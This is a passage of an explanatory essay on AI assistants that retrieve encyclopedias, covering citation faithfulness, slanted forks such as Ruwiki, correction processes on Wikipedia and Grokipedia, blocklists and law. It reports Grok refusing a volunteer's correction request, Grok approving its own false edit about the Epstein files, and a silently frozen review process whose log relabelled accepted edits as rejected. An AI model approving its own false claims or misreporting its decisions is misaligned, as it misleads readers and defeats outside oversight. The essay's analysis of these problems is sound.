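| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. Out of every 100 answers, the group with AI explanations accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly, which means they accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers and caught about 12. They were the quickest group and trusted the original AI system the most.

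Assistants that show the relevant paragraph beside the answer would therefore probably help people catch unsupported statements. But this experiment treated the article as the standard of truth, so participants could not go wrong by believing it.

### A slanted article that passes every test

Suppose an assistant retrieves the invented encyclopedia article that defends the police in Arden. Its answer mentions the demonstrators' guns, the injured officer and the fire, and cites the article after each statement.

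These citations have all four properties of a good citation that Wallat and colleagues list. They are correct, because the article supports every statement; faithful, because the model took the statements from it; appropriate, because they concern what the user asked about; and comprehensive, because every key point in the answer has one. But comprehensiveness covers only the points the answer makes. The permit, the lack of a warning and the wounds in the victims' backs appear in neither the answer nor the article, so they have no citations to test.

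All four properties concern how an answer relates to its source, so an answer can have them even if the source is inaccurate or unfair. Someone who checked the Arden answer as carefully as the best participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment would accept every sentence in it.

More faithful citation could make a fork more influential. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness is that if somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on other evidence, including its memory. If the developer has restricted the system to a fork and forbidden it to use its memory, a faithful model should repeat the fork's edit unless it declines to answer.

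An unfaithful system might give a better answer. It could answer from its training that most states regard Crimea as Ukrainian, while citing a Ruwiki page that does not support the claim. The system would score worse on a citation test, although its user would be better informed about Crimea.

Faithful citations are useful because they show which answers actually come from Ruwiki, but someone still has to judge whether to trust Ruwiki.

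### Are a few expert checkers enough?

Journalists and researchers can do the checking for readers, at least for the sources themselves. The comparison of Ruwiki with the Russian Wikipedia is relevant to any answer that cites Ruwiki, and reporters needed only a short test to find ChatGPT citing Grokipedia.

Checking whether answers match their sources also takes little time. People with the full article took 46 seconds per answer, and at that rate an expert could check 1,000 answers in less than 13 hours. Real answers would take longer than the short extracts in that experiment, but a newspaper or a university could still check a sample of this size.

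Slant takes more work to detect, because the expert has to compare the source with other accounts and know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Slant may also be rare in a random sample. If a fork changed 2 answers in 1,000, as in the earlier estimate for questions about random articles, the whole sample would contain about two examples. An expert's verdict can also go out of date if the source changes. When Tuquero examined Grokipedia in 2025, it had no feature that let readers see past edits.

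Faithfulness is harder for outsiders to check. Khan and Bhuyan had to change the retrieved passages and rerun the model, while van Dort and Heuss needed access to the model's internal calculations. Both teams could do this because they used open models. Outsiders studying a commercial assistant can read the page it cites, but they usually cannot change what it retrieves or see how it used the page.

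Experts also have to get their findings to the people who use the answers. A warning about Ruwiki helps a reader who has heard it and notices the name beside an answer. Most people do not open the sources, and the click data don't measure how many read the names. The operator could reach everyone by excluding or labelling the encyclopedia, so relying on expert checkers means relying on the operator to act on their findings.

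## Whether errors and slant can be contested and corrected

Someone who objects to a slanted article can complain to the assistant's operator or to the encyclopedia. An operator that learns of the slant can drop the source, or keep it and hope that the publisher fixes the article. Operators do sometimes respond, as Microsoft did after NPR's test of Bing, but complaints from ordinary users usually go no further than a feedback button. An encyclopedia at least has a procedure for handling complaints, and one correction there could reach every assistant that retrieves the page.

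### One objection on Wikipedia

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the Arden shooting mentions the demonstrators' guns but not the wounds in the victims' backs. A reader adds a sentence about the wounds and cites a human rights group. The sentence appears at once, and the page history records the time, the exact change and the account that made it.

An hour later, another editor reverts the change, restoring the earlier version, and gives "undue weight" as the reason. The reader could put the sentence back, but an editor who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours can expect a block. Editors are supposed to move the argument to the article's public talk page and discuss whether the group is reliable and how much other sources say about the wounds. These discussions can be very detailed. 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* quotes editors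 deciding which deaths count as unusual, one of whom argued that "there is nothing unusual about hippos killing people".

If the two editors can't agree, they can ask a third for an opinion, post on a noticeboard, or open a request for comment, which invites the wider community and typically runs for 30 days. An editor who took no part in the discussion may then summarise the outcome, and is meant to weigh the arguments against policy instead of counting votes. The Arbitration Committee rules on editors' behaviour, not on article content, so no one can make a final ruling on what the article says about the wounds.

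When a discussion ends without agreement, the article usually stays as it was before the dispute. This works against anyone trying to repair an omission, because the missing material stays out. For contentious claims about living people, the default is the reverse. Editors should remove such a claim immediately if it lacks a good source, and anyone who wants to restore it has to supply one.

### One objection on Grokipedia

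Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia but cannot edit it themselves. They select a passage, describe the change in a form and add sources. Grok reviews the suggestion, and the article's public log shows it as "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and finally, if approved, "implemented".

*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) follows a real objection through this process. Savage, a New York Times reporter, had found several invented controversies in Grokipedia's article about Savage's career. In one, a National Review writer had supposedly complained on 4 August 2020 that a Times article of 30 July quoted selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, but neither article existed.

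A volunteer using the name Virginia Belmont, who had already suggested more than 100 edits, asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct them. Grok refused, saying that the request was too vague and went beyond the selected passage, and that the post was self-published by a person with a motive to remove criticism. Savage thought this was a reasonable general policy, but it left no obvious way to prove a negative, since no independent source reports that a quarrel between two journalists never took place.

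Belmont tried again, challenging only the Clinesmith claim and adding a Justice Department press release. The plea agreement dated from 19 August, after both of the supposed articles. Grok deleted the claim and now called Savage's blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the article. Savage carried on alone and eventually got most of the other false claims corrected or removed.

To its credit, the system gave written reasons and fixed a serious error. But the objection succeeded because the invented story happened to contain an impossible date. If Grok had dated the imaginary articles to September, Savage would have had no press release to cite. On Wikipedia, the person defending the claim would have had to produce the two articles, which do not exist.

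### When Grok reviews its own suggestions

Grok itself also suggests edits. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports on the analysis that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism made of the edit log. Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December 2025, overtook those from people, and grew to more than three-quarters of the total. Many seemed to follow trending topics or daily news on X.

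Grok's review screened out some suggestions, accepting about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. For example, it proposed adding that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict. But on 31 January it suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the previous day mentioned Musk several times.

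A model that reviews its own suggestions is likely to miss the errors that matter most. Suppose that 100 suggestions are false and that a reviewer with different knowledge would catch 80 of them. A reviewer with the same training and search results might catch only 20, because whatever made a false claim convincing the first time may do so again. The other 80 would enter the encyclopedia with a record of approval. This arrangement also lacks the separate forum that accountability requires, because one company's model proposes the change, judges it and writes the explanation.

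### The freeze

According to the Tow Center's data, the median suggestion in the early months received a decision in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson found that these decisions stopped in April 2026. They had noticed suggestions waiting for more than six weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other users had already suggested the same addition, and all of the requests were still in review.

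They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits between them.

- They found no accepted or rejected suggestion dated after late April, and 13,002 suggestions had no decision.
- Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April showed no change to the text of any article.
- Before the freeze, Grok had approved 76.5% of the suggested factual updates, which made up 97% of all submissions. Spam therefore does not explain the halt.

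The queue probably began to grow before the freeze. After April, people submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week, or about 3,200 by the time DiResta and Robertson published. If that average covers the same pages as the queue, roughly three-quarters of the 13,002 suggestions were already waiting.

The log had also become an unreliable record of Grok's decisions. Each suggestion refers to a particular passage, and an apparent rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on 14 March removed many of those passages. The software then changed the status of suggestions that Grok had accepted to "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive records ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live log now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. The relabelling may have lowered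 the 76.5% figure.

xAI announced nothing. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reports that the company did not answer The Verge's questions about it either. For people with false claims in their biographies, the only route to a correction had closed without notice.

Editing resumed in September. *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site CHIP Online, reported on 30 September that Grok was again checking some articles and processing users' suggestions. The next day, *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, confirmed that Grokipedia was accepting edits and described its new version, 0.3. The home page now lists the latest edits, and a redesigned live page shows more of them at once. This restores something like the public feed that had disappeared between January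 and March. It is unclear how much of the backlog Grok has cleared, and Adair was still reporting errors in November.

### Wikipedia's own barriers

Wikipedia's process is more open, but not necessarily easy to use. On many of the most disputed subjects, including the Arab–Israeli conflict and the war between Russia and Ukraine, English Wikipedia lets people edit articles only if their accounts are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. A newcomer can still leave a request on the talk page, where an established editor decides whether to act on it. This is rather like using Grokipedia's form, except that a person reads the request and may take days to answer.

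Experienced editors know which policy to cite and which noticeboard to use, and they have time for a 30-day discussion, unlike most people who have spotted a single mistake. Sanger's complaint about self-reinforcing source ratings applies to every stage of the dispute process. If conservative editors have left, the people who give third opinions, respond to requests for comment and summarise the responses will all come from those who stayed.

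Sanger wants to make the people with power over these disputes more accountable. One of his proposals, as DiResta describes it, is to publish the real names of arbitrators and other powerful editors so that readers can discover conflicts of interest that pseudonyms hide. But some members of a mainland Chinese editing group reportedly discussed denouncing Hong Kong editors to the police, and Russia may soon be able to prosecute Wikimedia volunteers. Naming every arbitrator would be most dangerous for those in the countries where they are most needed. Requiring arbitrators to disclose their conflicts privately to someone who can check them would meet part of Sanger's concern at less risk.

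DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions to Grokipedia, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. These contributors have no formal power over anyone else, which avoids Wikipedia's problem of entrenched editors. But their lack of power also meant that when the reviews stopped, even the most prolific could only complain on Reddit and X. One reported that a member of xAI's team had acknowledged the complaint but could not say when reviews would resume.

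When Grokipedia's correction process works, it may be quicker and less intimidating than Wikipedia's for fixing a simple mistake that an official source can confirm. Wikipedia has a greater advantage when the objection concerns slant, because someone who loses an argument there can appeal to other people, and later readers can find the argument and reopen it. This advantage was limited in the Croatian edition, where complaints went to the people they were about.

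The fourth premise of the argument for accountability is that someone can object and get an answer. This is true of Wikipedia for people with enough patience, and sometimes true of Grokipedia. In both cases the answer comes from the encyclopedia, and the operator of an assistant that repeats the error still hasn't had to explain anything.

### From a corrected page to a corrected answer

The fifth premise, that a correction reaches later answers, can fail because many assistants don't read the live page each time. A search engine keeps a stored copy of a page until it next visits the site. A closed corpus may come from a downloaded copy of the whole encyclopedia, and Lewis and colleagues were still using Wikipedia's text from December 2018 when they published in 2020. After each update, the system also has to split the changed article again, compute new vectors and delete the old ones. If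 it doesn't delete the old ones, the index holds both versions of the article.

The dates in the following timeline are invented. The article on Arden at first gives the number of dead as 2, and an editor corrects it to 12.

| Date | Event | Live Wikipedia page | Assistant using a search engine's copy | Assistant with a closed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer downloads Wikipedia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
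| 3 March | An editor changes the number to 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 March | Another editor reverts, citing the interior ministry | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 March | After a discussion, editors restore the correction | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 March | The search engine revisits the page | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 April | The developer rebuilds the corpus from a new download | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The closed corpus supplied the wrong number for 29 days after the first correction. If 20 people a day asked about the shooting, the corpus would have misinformed 580 of them, or far more if the developer updated it only once a year. Those people would not hear about the correction. A newspaper can print a correction, and an operator that stored its answers could find the affected users, but it would have to keep a record of what everyone had asked.

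Corrections take longer to reach copies on other sites, and a mirror may never update. By 2023, Ruwiki had left more than 97% of its copied articles unchanged. Those articles still contain any mistakes that Wikipedia has fixed since, unless Ruwiki's editors later imported the corrections. An open search on 12 March might return one page with the new number, 12, and two old copies with the old number, 2. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repeated text often outweighed a more credible source, so the model might choose the old number even though the search also returned the new one.

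If someone publishes an assistant's answer with the old number on a website, that page becomes another copy that the original correction will not change.

Corrections reach a model most slowly through training. A model that learned the old number keeps it until the developer trains the model again, and even then a program that removes near-duplicates could discard the corrected article instead of the old one. Retrieval can supply the right number in the meantime, but only if the model searches and uses the retrieved passage instead of the number it learned.

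All of these delays are in correcting a clear error. If editors add the fact about the wounds, the model can retrieve it once the index is refreshed, but a short answer may still leave it out.

### Blocking sources

An operator can exclude bad sources from retrieval rather than wait for them to be corrected. This is easy and effective against a fork, because one publisher controls the whole site, but it works much less well against a narrative that many sites repeat.

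In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how much a blocklist misses. In January 2024, their programs sent 360 queries in nine languages to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. The queries concerned 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm Europe. Each narrative had one neutral query and one that assumed it was true. Coders judged 2,183 of the returned pages and found that 388 (18%) supported the narrative.

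The researchers combined four public lists of propaganda websites into one blocklist. It caught 35% of the pages that supported the narrative and missed the other 251. About 173 of the missed pages (69%) were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Of the pages the blocklist flagged, 57% did not support the narrative.

A typical page that the blocklist missed was a commentary in the German newspaper taz, which argued that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. No sensible developer would block taz for that. The study counts a page as "supporting" a narrative if it answers yes to a question such as whether the United States strives for global dominance. Many people with no connection to the Kremlin would also answer yes, and some of these claims are at least partly defensible. The finding that a blocklist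 misses most of this material is sound, but it does not show that mainstream sites publish most Russian propaganda. The coders also agreed only moderately about which pages supported a narrative.

The alternative is to judge each page by its text. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, found 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 73% of the pages it flagged were correct. If 180 of 1,000 pages supported a narrative, it would catch about 124, miss 56 and wrongly flag 46. The smaller models tended to flag any page on the subject, even if it only reported the narrative without supporting it. Newer models may do better.

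That kind of filter could remove good articles about the war along with propaganda, and it would never flag the second Arden encyclopedia, which leaves facts out but supports no false claim. Sanger's objection to Wikipedia's source list is stronger against a company's private blocklist, because Wikipedia's editors publish their ratings and the discussions behind them. An operator could address much of this objection by publishing the list, giving a reason for each entry, and letting blocked sites appeal to someone outside the company.

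### Publishing the corpus, or letting users choose it

An operator could also publish the corpus. This is simple for a closed corpus, and it would show which encyclopedias the assistant never consults. A date beside each source would show how old the text is. In open search, the corpus is most of the web, so the operator would instead have to disclose the passages retrieved for each answer, including those the model did not cite.

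The strongest objection is that such disclosure would help manipulators most. Ordinary users will not read a list of sources, but a network trying to influence chatbots has a strong incentive to study which pages they fetch and write more like them. This is a good argument against publishing detailed ranking rules but a weaker one against naming the corpus, because a determined network can already learn a lot about it by asking thousands of questions and recording the citations. Giving auditors the full record and the public a shorter list would reduce the risk.

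Letting users choose their sources seems to avoid the dispute over neutrality. A Haredi family could select Hamichlol and a critic of Wikipedia could select Grokipedia, and neither would have to persuade anyone else. Anthropic's search tool already lets developers restrict answers to approved websites, so giving users a similar setting should not be technically difficult. Like Sanger's proposal for parallel articles with declared viewpoints, letting users choose has the merit that readers know whose account they are getting.

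A setting that lets users choose their sources would suit personal taste better than it would correct errors. People tend to choose sources they already agree with, and they are least likely to notice slant in those sources. If everyone who distrusts Ruwiki excludes it, its remaining users will seldom complain about an omission. The setting also does nothing for people who keep the default, which somebody still has to choose.

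Pooling several parties' sources made answers more consistent in the state media experiment. An operator could let users add a preferred encyclopedia to the pool without removing the others. Users would then get the account they favour and might also see what it leaves out. This would not satisfy readers who want a filter, as many of Hamichlol's do. For them, a clear label on each answer may be the most an operator can reasonably insist on.

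### What the law requires

None of the main laws on AI gives the public a general right to know which documents an assistant may retrieve. They mostly regulate how developers train models or what models may produce.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect on retrieved sources |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Text used to train general-purpose models | None, unless the model learns from the retrieved text |
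| US federal guidance on "unbiased AI" | Language models that federal agencies buy | Indirect, through the neutrality of the answers |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Training data and the output of public services | Indirect, since the operator is responsible for the output |
| Russia's 2017 law on blocked websites | Search engines | Direct, since they must remove links to blocked sites |

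The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, large developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text scraped from them. The template excludes documents that a model only retrieves while answering. A company might therefore have to list Ruwiki if it trained a model on it, but not if its assistant only retrieved Ruwiki articles, even every day. Listing a domain also doesn't show which articles the model was trained on, or when they were scraped.

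An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a stronger but narrow right to require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. If an assistant's answers included an invented scandal about someone in Europe, that person could use this right, and the operator would have to respond. Nobody could use it to add the wounds to an answer about Arden or to challenge a description of Crimea.

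In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued by the budget office that December calls for vendors to provide documentation and a way for users to report answers that break these principles. These rules are a modest version of the fourth premise, limited to government purchases.

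The order does not settle how it would apply if a vendor sold an agency an assistant that answered only from a fork. Choosing that corpus could count as building in a partisan judgement. The vendor could reply that the citations make the judgement visible, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT and Grokipedia. The rule would be hard to apply to omissions, since users cannot readily see what a source left out.

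China's written rules come closest to the procedure that critics of Western assistants ask for. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must provide a convenient channel for complaints, publish how they handle them and how long it takes, and report the result. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and inform the authorities, even if the content came from a retrieved page. But the same rules require output to uphold "core socialist values", so the procedure would be more likely to remove an accurate account of the Tiananmen Square massacre than to restore one.

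Russian law requires search engines that serve Russian users to remove links to websites the state has blocked, so an assistant that depends on such an engine loses those links too. If the authorities block the Wikimedia Foundation's sites, as they have warned, the assistant could still retrieve Ruwiki's article about a Ukrainian bay, but not the Wikipedia article that places the bay in Ukraine.
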